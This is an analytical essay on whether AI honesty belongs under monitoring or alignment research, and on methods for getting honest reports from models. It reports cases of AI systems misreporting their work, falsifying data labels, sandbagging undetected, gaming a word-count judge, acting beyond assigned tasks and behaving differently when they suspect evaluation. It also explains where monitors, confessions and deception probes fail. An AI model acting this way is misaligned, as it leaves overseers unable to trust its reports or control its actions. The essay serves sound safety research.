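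Two cases serve as precedents for strategic deception. In an experiment by Ofria, simple digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being observed and "play dead", then behaved differently once the observation ended. Volkswagen designed cars to get past emissions monitors. In both cases, the monitor recorded unrepresentative behaviour because passing it brought an advantage, though the system made no false statement about itself.

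They apply their general remedy for hazardous capabilities, preventing or removing them through training, to deception as well. They admit that it may be hard to tell whether a capability is gone or only harder to see. They don't mention that misleading people and explaining things to them both depend on predicting what a listener will conclude, so a system that lost the first ability might well lose much of the second. Engineers object to a system using its ability to mislead, and whether it does so depends on what it is trying to do.

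Hendrycks and colleagues return to deception in the alignment section, where they discuss human approval as a stand-in for what people really want. They call susceptibility to deception a notable failure of this stand-in. They suggest defences drawn largely from monitoring: detectors that spot deceptive behaviour, research on honesty, and systems that verify statements people can't check in a reasonable time. They also suggest having systems argue against each other to establish the truth.

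In its alignment section, just before briefly mentioning honesty as a virtue in chatbots, the 2021 paper notes that sociopaths are intelligent and morally aware, but that this knowledge doesn't necessarily lead them to act morally. Likewise, knowing the truth doesn't necessarily bring an inclination to tell it. The paper traces deception to an objective, but still groups its main research programme on honesty with monitoring tools.

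### Evidence of strategic deception

Shi and colleagues list several documented cases of strategic deception. CICERO, an AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, planned its betrayals of allies in advance. GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would help it with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In an experiment, a model traded on inside information and then covered it up. These cases show that AI systems can deceive strategically, though CICERO was playing a game in which betrayal is a normal move.

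Two results from ordinary training are more worrying for an operator. Models optimised on user feedback learned to identify vulnerable users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. An evaluator who didn't resemble a vulnerable user would have seen nothing wrong. In other work that Shi and colleagues cite, adding as little as 1% misaligned examples to training data reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. This is some evidence that honesty depends on a model's wider dispositions and that developers can't adjust it separately.

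OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the most detailed recent account, gives two reasons for paying special attention to deception of users. The first, which Hendrycks and colleagues also gave in 2021, is that a model that misrepresents its work makes it harder for people to supervise it. The second is that such deception may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. This second reason treats a false report as a symptom of the model's goals.

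OpenAI tested how often its models misdescribed their coding work, for instance by claiming to have completed or verified something when they hadn't. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did this about four times as often as the later Astra. When a task called for an unavailable search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it, so the rates in normal use should be lower. A false claim to have run a test may also be just a learned habit.

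Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for strategic deception, had access to a nearly finished version of Astra for three days. In one of Apollo's six test environments, Astra worked on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Apollo counted the runs in which Astra falsified data labels.

| Model and condition | Runs | Runs with falsified labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 36 (36%) |
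| Astra, baseline | 10,000 | 17 (0.17%) |
| Astra, with the welfare harms of inaccurate data explained | 20,000 | 0 |

In some cases Astra repeated the falsehood when a person asked about it afterwards, or withheld a correction. There were no falsifications in the 20,000 control runs, where an explanation gave the model a reason to think false labels would do harm. At the baseline rate there would have been about 34, so their absence is very unlikely to be luck. The falsified labels therefore weren't random slips, and this result is what one would expect if the model had been choosing them for a purpose. But the explanation may also have simply reminded the model to be accurate. Separating the two possibilities would require a control that stressed accuracy without mentioning welfare.

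Astra's low baseline rate is hard to interpret because the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. This happened in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. A model that values honesty and a model that values passing tests both have reason to behave well when they think they are being tested. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

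A separate OpenAI study partly addresses this. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra received 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned being evaluated, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness of evaluation doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still might. The flags also covered many kinds of misbehaviour besides deception, such as deleting data without permission.

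The UK's AI Security Institute saw something closer to the second illustration above when it placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges. In some runs, the model invented identities to deceive software developers and made legitimate contributions to their project to build trust before trying to slip in malicious code. Astra took malicious actions outside its assigned targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. The pattern still fits Shi and colleagues' conditions quite well, because a plan to earn the developers' trust makes little sense unless the model represents what they will believe.

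In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at completing complex work but less reliable when explaining how it had done so.

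OpenAI will keep the same underlying model, look for the cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company is thus trying to correct the model's false reports as it would any other unwanted behaviour, by changing what training rewards. The press accounts give no rates, and "deceptive behaviour" may include false claims with no strategy behind them. But the false reports and the unauthorised actions appeared together in a model that had become more persistent, as one would expect if a stronger drive to finish the task caused both.

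### Most falsehoods have duller causes

A defender of the monitoring view could accept all this and reply that strategic deception is a small part of the problem. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who submitted citations that a language model had invented. Studies have found that models fabricate from 6% to over 90% of the citations they give, depending on the model and the task. Explaining these fabrications does not require a hidden objective. Better calibration and training against invented facts would help, and operators need that help now.

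This is right about present harms, and Shi and colleagues themselves regard the future prevalence of strategic deception as an open question. But the number of falsehoods is a poor measure of the harm they do. In the second illustration, 1,000 of the 1,020 wrong answers are honest mistakes, but the 20 lies may still do most of the damage because the system chooses when to lie. Honest mistakes can also usually be corrected without resistance, whereas a system with a stake in the matter may work against the correction.

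If sycophancy becomes strategic once a model understands its raters, the change could also go unnoticed because the model's outputs might stay the same. An operator who classified the sycophancy correctly one year could then be wrong the next.

### Whether people could catch it

If people could reliably detect deception, it would be one more hazard for monitors to find, and honesty research could still be classed as monitoring. Sometimes they can detect it, as when OpenAI's tests caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The 20 lies in the illustration are also easy to find if the engineer knows where to look. Suppose they all fall among 100 answers about the high-pressure alarm, of which 90 would otherwise have been right. Only 70 are now right, and the 20-point drop is much larger than the standard error of 3 points.

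To choose that group, however, she needs some idea of what the system stands to gain. She has reason to separate the alarm questions from the rest only if she suspects that a false belief about the alarm would serve the system's objective, so monitoring becomes partly an inquiry into the system's goals.

Sahbane and colleagues' experiments with two small games show what a complete check for deception requires. In a method called shielding, a program tests each new policy for deception during training and lets the agent adopt it only if it passes. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. However, the program had to check every possible situation, which was feasible only because the games were tiny, and it needed an honest policy to start from. The researchers compared shielding with a method that cuts the link between the signaller's choices and the target's response during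 training, so that lying brings no reward. This method also produced honest play in the war game. In the other game, where the signaller could gain only by influencing the target, the signaller learned nothing because useful advice no longer brought a reward either.

Larger systems are harder to check. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Transformer, an AI publication, quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, describes fewer attempts at misbehaviour with better concealment as "exactly the scary combination". From outside, this is hard to tell from real improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the company's primary lever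 against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

Even a perfect lie detector would only show the engineer that the system's 5% estimate for a valve was insincere. She would know not to rely on it, but she still wouldn't know that the real estimate was 30%. Methods that aim to recover the real estimate are a separate line of research.

### What a category commits anyone to

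The argument from strategic deception may seem to have no bearing on how honesty is classified. Someone can list honesty under monitoring in a research agenda and still accept the whole argument, because the heading doesn't imply anything about what causes a model to lie. Hendrycks and colleagues also freely used monitoring research to address problems they had listed under alignment.

That is true, so the argument doesn't prove the 2021 classification false. But classifications influence which tests people run. A team that thinks of the system's "90%" as an instrument reading will compare past readings with what happened and be satisfied when they match, and the system with 20 lies passes that test. If the team thinks of the "90%" as an action instead, it will ask the same question twice, once when a true answer wouldn't hinder the system's goals and once when it would lead the engineer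 to stop production, and compare the answers.

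## The 2022 transfer of honesty from monitoring to alignment

By June 2022, Hendrycks had moved honesty into alignment, the area concerned with what systems pursue, and had left calibration under monitoring. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post by Woodside and Hendrycks (10 June 2022), lists "Honest AI" under alignment, next to research on making systems averse to gaining power, and lists calibration under monitoring as "Interpretable Uncertainty". Three days later, Hendrycks and Mazeika posted the first of seven versions of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. The paper uses the same two headings and names dishonesty among the hazards that alignment research should reduce.

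Hendrycks was also preparing a course for machine learning students. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* places a lecture on "Honest Models" under alignment and one on "Interpretable Uncertainty" under monitoring. In his February 2023 talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, he again treated honesty as an alignment topic.

| Document | Date | Honesty | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
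| Hendrycks and colleagues | September 2021, revised 16 June 2022 | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Woodside and Hendrycks | 10 June 2022 | Alignment | Monitoring |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | 13 June 2022, revised until September | Alignment | Monitoring |
| *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* | 2022 | Alignment | Monitoring |
| *Surveying Safety Research Directions* | February 2023 | Alignment | Only mentioned as part of truthfulness |

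When Hendrycks and colleagues posted a revision of the 2021 paper on 16 June 2022, they kept calibration and honest outputs together under monitoring. Hendrycks was therefore an author of two classifications available that week, one with honesty under monitoring and the other with it under alignment. The abstract listed with the revision describes alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards", the same phrase that Woodside and Hendrycks use, so the two classifications shared a definition of alignment but differed on where to put honesty.

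Hendrycks doesn't seem to have announced or explained the move, so any account of his reasons is partly inference. In a footnote to the post, he and Woodside write that detecting lies "would best fit under Monitoring" and that they kept it with the rest of honesty research "for simplicity". This implies that they thought only the other half of the topic, building models that assert just what they believe to be true, belonged under alignment.

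### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika connect the four research areas to an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard term covers how severe and common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A company can reduce the risk from a chemical leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building the plant far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, so the equation is for sorting precautions, not calculating risk.

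In this scheme, alignment reduces the hazards inherent in a model, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three.

Calibration fits the exposure term fairly well. Suppose the engineer's review system gives a faulty software change a 55% chance of being safe, when an overconfident system would have given it 90%, so she holds the change back. The change is still faulty, but the plant never runs it.

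An inclination to deceive, by contrast, is itself a source of danger, like a toxic chemical stored on the site. Training that inclination out of a system resembles switching to a safer chemical. Hendrycks and Mazeika also define a *threat* as a hazard "with intent to exploit a vulnerability". They don't apply the term to dishonest models, but it would suit a system that understates the risk of a valve failure because it predicts that the engineer can't check.

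A longer version of the equation divides the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika say this ability may be zero once people lose control of a strong AI system. This makes deception worse than most hazards, because a system that hides its plans until nobody can stop it is discovered too late for people to respond.

The equation describes the risk from one hazard at a time, so the classification of honesty research depends on the hazard. If the hazard is a bad maintenance schedule, an honest report about it lowers the plant's exposure, and honesty research looks like monitoring. If the hazard is the system's willingness to mislead the engineer, the same research lowers the hazard itself and looks like alignment. Hendrycks could therefore have moved honesty from monitoring to alignment without changing his definitions, by considering a different hazard.

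### Deception as the main motivation

The 2022 texts suggest that he did change it. Woodside and Hendrycks begin their case for honest AI with models that, to gain an advantage, make statements they "in some sense" know to be false. Such a model could prepare a treacherous turn. Researchers could prevent this by detecting the dishonesty or by making models so reliably honest that operators could just ask them about their plans.

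The post repeats, almost word for word, the 2021 argument that honest models give human monitors a more accurate impression of what the models believe. But the argument now appears in a list of "other motivation formulations", alongside the claim that honesty helps AI systems cooperate and makes collusion between them harder.

I doubt the transfer reflects a change of mind about deception, since Hendrycks had already told readers of the Alignment Newsletter in 2021 that honesty could prevent treacherous turns. The audience had changed, though. The 2021 paper kept existential risk in the background for its academic readers, whereas the post was about that risk. My guess is that Hendrycks classified honesty by its role in preventing deception once he could write openly about that role.

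The closest thing to a stated rationale for the transfer is in Woodside and Hendrycks's list of criticisms of anomaly detection. One criticism is that a detector could catch an AI system deceiving people but "would not directly make the system desire to be honest". Woodside and Hendrycks don't endorse every criticism they list, but this one rests on the same distinction as their classification, between detecting deception and removing the desire to deceive.

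### Honesty without truthfulness

The 2021 paper treated honest and truthful outputs together. In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks chose the narrower notion of honesty. They said they wanted to avoid "capabilities externalities", where safety research also makes models more capable in general. They regard truthfulness as a mixture of accuracy, calibration and honesty. Improving accuracy is already the main aim of machine learning, so a researcher could relabel almost any progress as safety work by calling it truthfulness. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks gives the example of someone who makes a model better at classifying images and presents the result as a safety paper.

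Honesty research seemed safer to Woodside and Hendrycks because they saw little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable. They thought models might even have more incentive to be dishonest as they got better at it. But they saw one way the research could backfire. A good lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model hadn't been using in its answers, which developers could then use to build more advanced systems.

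This reasoning explains why Hendrycks and Mazeika dropped truthfulness, but not why honesty and calibration ended up in different areas. They recommend both to researchers who want to improve safety without improving general capabilities.

Part of it may be that they needed different priorities. Woodside and Hendrycks give separate ratings, on a scale of one to three, to the two halves of what had been a single topic in 2021:

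| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretable Uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The single middling mark for neglectedness in 2021 had covered both honest outputs, which hardly anyone studied, and calibration, which was crowded. They estimated that calibration had roughly three times as many researchers as anomaly detection, itself a fairly established field. These ratings are a good reason to list the two topics separately, but both could have stayed under monitoring as separate entries.

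### Calibration and the dials of a chemical plant

Woodside and Hendrycks compare calibrating a model's uncertainty to calibrating the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are unreliable, operators may stop looking at them and miss a warning. That danger comes from too little trust, whereas the 2021 paper focuses more on operators who defer to a system too readily. A bad dial can lead to either error, and both cause harm through what the operator does.

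Under the comparison with a plant's dials, calibration fits naturally under monitoring because a dial has no goals. Some of the research also resembles maintaining dials, since Woodside and Hendrycks note that many calibration methods adjust only the confidence of a fixed model.

They also advise against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration, because it mixes calibration with accuracy and tends to improve as models become more capable. Foster and Hart recommend the same score, but for a different purpose. A researcher who wants to show that a method improved safety specifically should separate calibration from accuracy, while an operator choosing between systems needs to know about both.

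One use of calibration in the 2022 texts doesn't fit the dial comparison. Woodside and Hendrycks want AI models that stand in for human values to be appropriately uncertain about ethics. If such a model is overconfident in a dubious moral theory, another system that pursues whatever the model scores highly could take that theory to an extreme. Better calibration here changes what the system pursues, possibly without any operator reading the figures, so it reduces a hazard under the risk equation. Woodside and Hendrycks still list it under monitoring, presumably because most calibration research is about operators.

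### Criticisms of honesty research

Woodside and Hendrycks list objections to each research area, including ones they don't share. They report complaints that honest AI researchers goad models into lying in contrived situations instead of studying lies in realistic ones, and that the tools for detecting dishonesty are very fragile. Later work has partly answered the first complaint. For instance, OpenAI replayed real tasks its employees had given to its coding agent. Woodside and Hendrycks also warn that adaptive models that understand their own situation might get around the honesty techniques of the time. This concern looks stronger now that models often mention in their reasoning that someone may be testing them.

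Another criticism is that a completely honest model would be unpleasant. It might turn into a cynical activist who tears down people's basic beliefs, which would be bad for users and for business. But this objection applies only to a model that volunteers every unwelcome thought, which their definition of honesty doesn't require.

The most serious objection is that selecting for honesty may not remove systems that seek power. Suppose developers build many powerful systems and keep only those that pass honesty tests. They reject a system that plans to gain power and lies about it, because its statements conflict with what it represents as true. They also reject one that admits to the plan. But they may keep a system that tends to gain power without representing this tendency to itself. If an engineer asks whether it is trying to take more control of a plant, it sincerely answers no. Woodside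 and Hendrycks describe such power-seeking as "unconscious".

*Truthful AI* raised a similar worry about training that rewards a system for coming to believe something false. Here the system only has to lack a true belief about itself, even if training gave it no false ones. How likely this is depends on the kind of power-seeking. A scheduling system could easily come to prefer schedules that leave more decisions to itself without knowing that it does. It is harder to see how a system could carry out a long and flexible plan to take control without representing the plan's purpose somewhere, and a good enough test might find that representation. Even so, the objection shows why alignment requires more than honesty, and Woodside and Hendrycks list aversion to power as a separate problem.

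Critics of calibration object instead that it helps operators and inspectors without directly reducing inherent hazards. Hendrycks and Mazeika's general answer is that accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and an analysis that counts only direct ones leaves out factors such as poor monitoring tools and operators who ignore warnings. This argument defends calibration as safety research but accepts the critics' description of what calibration does.

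### Feigned uncertainty

The division is hardest to apply when a system pretends to be unsure. Suppose a software change will disable a high-pressure alarm that often interrupts production. The system reviewing the change aims to keep production high and is almost certain that the change will disable the alarm, but it tells the engineer, "There is a 50% chance that this disables the alarm." This is a lie, because the figure misstates the system's estimate. It is also a calibration failure, because the claims about the alarm that the system makes with 50% confidence are nearly always true.

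Both 2022 headings therefore cover the case. Treating the system's stated confidence as a dial reading to be corrected works badly if the system feigns uncertainty only some of the time. Suppose it makes 100 claims at 50% confidence. It is actually unsure about 80 of them, and 40 of those are true. The other 20 are about the alarm, and all of them are true. Since 60 of the 100 claims are true, the engineer corrects the label from 50% to 60%. The calibration error on these claims is now zero, but 60% is 10 points too high for the sincere claims and still 40 points too low for those about the alarm.

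The record would be the same whether the system's low confidence about the alarm was sincere or feigned. If it was sincere, she could give the system better information or, once she noticed the pattern, use a separate correction for alarm questions. If it was feigned, that correction might work for a while, but the system would have a reason to start feigning somewhere else, so a lasting fix would have to change what it gains from her doubt.

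The 2022 division can handle feigned uncertainty if researchers sort failures by cause, with sincere errors under calibration and insincere ones under honesty. To do this, they first need to find out what the system really estimated, which they can't tell from the confidence figures alone. Woodside and Hendrycks themselves classify detecting that kind of lie as monitoring in a footnote.

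## Attempts to obtain honest reports whatever the system's goals

When a system's goals depend on what people believe, correcting its past figures won't reliably recover its actual estimates. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get honest reports from a system without first giving it better goals. If they succeeded, the engineer could rely on the scheduling system's account of its valves even though the system pursues only output, and honesty research could reasonably still be classed as monitoring. They have tried rewarding a separate report for honesty, training a model to report what it knows, reading its internal states, and designing predictors without goals. None of these approaches requires the system to have good goals, but each assumes something about which goals training produces.

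### A second report with its own reward

Reinforcement learning usually combines many qualities of an answer into one reward, including correctness, style and obedience to rules. A model that cheated on a task can lose reward by admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this penalty. After the model has answered, it receives a request for a second output, called a confession, with three parts:

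1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
3. a list of uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession cannot affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. The forecaster in the earlier illustration exaggerated because it gained g × r from being believed, and separating the rewards is an attempt to make g zero.

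OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, invented facts and broken instructions. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, it would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved half the time.

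OpenAI also trained a model against a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions. These became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures, even though it could have learned to fool the judge there too.

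*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing how easily each kind of output gets past a judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, falsely denying the trick might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But an honest confession can point to the exact line of code that contains the trick, which makes it easy to verify. As long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

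Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Such a confession is honest but false, and a separate reward can't correct it because the model isn't aware of anything to confess.

In follow-up work, Barak and colleagues somewhat improved the training. It made a model that had misbehaved more likely to state that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. But the missing motive may matter most to an operator, because it distinguishes strategic deception from an ordinary mistake.

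A confession also covers only what someone thought to ask about. In the researchers' tests, a monitor checking whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer often did worse with confessions than with the model's written reasoning. Monitoring that reasoning is a useful complement to confessions as long as the reasoning remains informative, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

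### A stake outside the reward

The two rewards are separate only during training. The scheduling system would still have a reason to deny that it ignored the valves if confessing would halt production. Confession training therefore assumes that the system either cares about the reward for its report or has formed a habit of reporting honestly, and that it doesn't care enough about what people do afterwards to lie.

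A calculation with invented numbers shows how checking affects this assumption. Suppose an honest confession earns one point with probability 0.9, and a false denial earns one with probability 0.5. The system also loses L points' worth of its objective if the engineer learns what it did, which happens if it confesses or the judge sees through its denial. Confessing is worth 0.9 − L and denying is worth 0.5 − 0.5L, so confessing is better for the system only while L is below 0.8. If the judge caught nine denials in ten, confessing would be better until L reached 8. But if denials passed as often as honest confessions, denying would be better whenever L was above zero.

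A LessWrong discussion, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, includes an objection about that last case. One commenter accepts the argument for today's models but doubts it will hold much longer. Checking a model's claim that "this is fine" can be as hard as checking the original work. The commenter still expects confession training to help while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with.

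OpenAI describes confessions as mainly a "monitoring and diagnostic tool", since they reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. That makes them exactly the kind of tool required on the monitoring view, provided that the reports stay honest when honesty would disadvantage the system.

### The diamond and the camera

A reporter can also give false answers even when its goals give it no reason to. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people.

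The actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Some might let a thief take the diamond and then alter the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. This is *latent* knowledge, which is inside the model but doesn't appear in its output.

The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own representation of the room into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from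 the video and the actions.

| Situation | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief has taken it, and the camera is working | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief has taken it and altered the camera undetectably | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can cover only the first two situations, because people would label the third one wrongly. The reporters give identical answers in those two, so they have the same loss. But predictable mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people get 20 of 1,000 training questions wrong in a predictable way, the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 980.

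The human simulator gives a false answer about the diamond because it learned to match people's judgements, which agreed with the truth throughout training. It has no goal that the theft or the false answer would serve. Developers therefore have to ask what the reporter learned to aim at, even when there is no hidden objective to uncover.

### Why better training data may not settle it

Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer considers only three others. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the answer wrong, so training will penalise it. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 will pass, even though it will still miss tampering that relies on physics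 nobody understands.

Giving people AI assistants to extend their understanding raises this limit but doesn't remove it, because the predictor may learn facts through training that would take much more computation to discover and explain through ordinary science. Christiano and colleagues insist on methods that work even in such worst cases, since a method that depends on people keeping up could fail soon after systems surpass them. They think training might most naturally produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator, but they want a reason to expect it.

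The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which covers a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), describes another approach. It uses pairs of worlds with identical camera footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. Such a reporter might still not be honest, though, because its answers could vary with some other detail of the predictor's state.

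Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the difficulty into a theorem. They count an answer y to a question about Y as honest if the system considers no other answer more probable. That is, for every possible answer ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes),

where Pr stands for the system's own probabilities. A system that is 51% sure the diamond is safe and one that is 99% sure would both be honest in answering "yes", so an operator who wants to know how sure the system is needs calibration as well.

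They first prove an encouraging result. With enough ability and information, a system's best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are also the true ones. Rewarding true answers then rewards honesty too, at least on questions that evaluators can judge. Their other theorems concern a system that performs optimally under any change in its environment:

- If evaluators make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, it will become a simulator of the evaluators.
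- If evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, it may still become a simulator, unless the training procedure has some way of preferring an honest system over other equally capable ones.

The second of these covers only whether misgeneralisation is possible, not how likely it is. Misgeneralisation might still be avoided if training favours direct translation for some other reason, such as simplicity, or if developers use feedback from inside the model as well as from its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest experiments on this internal feedback.

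*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes relying on generalisation in a different way. Developers would train a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it each time how good the oversight is. When using the model, they would ask for the answer suited to an ideal evaluator. This assumes that the model extrapolates from better evaluators to the truth. It might instead extrapolate to an unusually thorough person, as in the example of the 100 weaknesses.

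### A reviewer inside the same model

The best evidence that honesty can carry over comes from a model trained to hide something. In a test Anthropic designed, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model exploits fictional preferences of its reward model and denies doing so. For example, it adds a country's population in brackets because it has learned that this earns a higher score. Because the preferences are fictional, a reviewer who knows only what good answers look like cannot recognise them.

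In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave an open replication of this model a second "honest persona", a small set of additional weights that stays off while the model answers, so training it can't change how the model behaves. The researchers then switch the persona on, and it reviews the answer using the model's internal states. Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers, so this method comes closer to improving a system's reports while leaving the system alone.

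| Reviewer | Exploiting answers it flagged | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The persona, trained on data from an ordinary Llama model | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The persona, trained on the concealing model's data, with related topics left out | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The ordinary Llama model caught nearly half the cases from visible clues alone, so not all of the persona's 96% depends on hidden knowledge. But the persona also named particular invented preferences, which is hard to explain if it was only reading the text. The last row is especially relevant to the vault example. The researchers had removed reward hacking, sycophancy and two other related topics from the training data, and the persona still reported the exploitation.

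The results warrant caution, partly because Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four prompts. More importantly, developers had trained the concealing model to deny what it did, and nothing suggests that it did so to protect an objective. The persona shares nearly all its weights with the model it reviews, so the method assumes that any goals in those weights won't also shape the review. This experiment couldn't test that assumption.

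### Reading honesty from internal states

Instead of asking for a report, researchers can look for signs of deception in the numbers that a model computes as it works, called activations. The usual tool is a linear probe. If x is a list of activations, the probe calculates a score

s = w · x + b,

by multiplying each activation by a weight in w, adding up the results and then adding a constant b. A standard function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to examples labelled honest or deceptive, usually without changing the model.

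Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025 and tested them on situations unlike those in training. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. Logistic regression, the kind of probe described above, was better than the other methods the team compared at separating deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception.

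How well a probe transfers depends on the new situation. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) starts with role-playing examples from that study and a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for telling deceptive examples from honest ones. The middle column shows the results of using only the directions in the activations that seemed relevant to deception when the researchers examined them.

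| Test | Original probe | Selected directions | Estimated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing directions helped the probe a lot on insider trading, but it still did little better than chance on deliberate underperformance, which was least like the training examples.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

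Suppose these rates applied to the earlier illustration, in which 20 of 10,200 answers were lies. At the 2% setting, the engineer would review about 215 flagged answers and find 11 of the lies. If she reviewed 215 answers at random, she would probably find none. The probe would therefore be a useful monitor, although it would miss the other nine lies.

In *AgentDecept*, the falsehoods also came from one system and the activations from another. The researchers replayed records of Google's Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The result shows that another model's internal states register falsification when it processes the record, but not that anyone has read what Gemini held to be true.

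### The shortage of reliable examples

To find out whether a probe detects strategic deception, researchers need examples they know are strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough such examples. A model's false statement might be only a trained reflex, like that of a dog that has learned to whine at the door to get into the garden. One would have to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical to find out whether it is trying to change the owner's mind. Few tests of language models include a comparable check.

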